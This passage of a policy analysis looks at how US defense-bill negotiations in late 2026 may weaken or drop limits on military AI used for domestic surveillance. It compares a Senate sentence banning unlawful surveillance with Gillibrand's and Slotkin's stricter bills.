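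The delay matters for the surveillance language because senators could have offered amendments to repair it during a floor debate. When the Senate fails to pass its own defense bill, as it did for fiscal 2025, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees usually negotiate a compromise from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. Each chamber then votes on the result with little or no chance to change it. A provision that appears in only one of the two bills is easier to drop. House members had proposed AI limits of their own, including an amendment with a warning about AI tracking and profiling. The House Rules Committee posted that amendment in June, but posting an amendment does not make it part of the bill.

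The executive branch has little reason to fight the Senate's sentence. It is compatible with what the Pentagon has said since February, that mass surveillance is illegal and that it wants AI for any lawful use. President Trump's June memorandum already forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Officials would have much more to object to in Gillibrand's bill. They could reasonably complain that it might stop the NSA from using AI on a court-approved target, or that it would require a senior official's approval for routine security software. These objections justify redrafting the bill, but not leaving domestic surveillance to the Department's discretion.

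Advocates have asked for more than the committee provided. The Center for American Progress urged Congress in October to use the defense act to put robust limits on military AI, and the privacy groups opposed to renewing Section 702 wanted to keep that program out of the act. The same negotiators face both requests. They could agree to renew Section 702 and include the weak AI sentence, which would let the program's supporters claim that the same bill protected privacy.

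Congress had not passed a final version by 5 December. That day, Christian (2026) warned in *They're Voting On It In The Dark*, a blog post campaigning against a different section of the bill, that negotiators were settling the text out of public view. Christian welcomed the possibility that the bill would fail before the new Congress arrived, because its supporters would then have to start over.

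S. 4113, Gillibrand's bill and any defense bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Slotkin can reintroduce her text, but it will need a new number, a new referral and new votes. Democrats will control both chambers by then, so a Democrat will lead the Armed Services Committee and decide whether to take it up. President Trump could still veto it.

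If the defense bill passes first with section 1647 intact, the surveillance sentence will stay in the U.S. Code after Slotkin's bill lapses. Government lawyers could then argue that Congress considered her demand for an individualized legal basis and enacted a ban without it. Courts treat such arguments with caution because legislators drop words for many reasons, but the argument would make it harder to interpret the weaker sentence as including her stricter standard.
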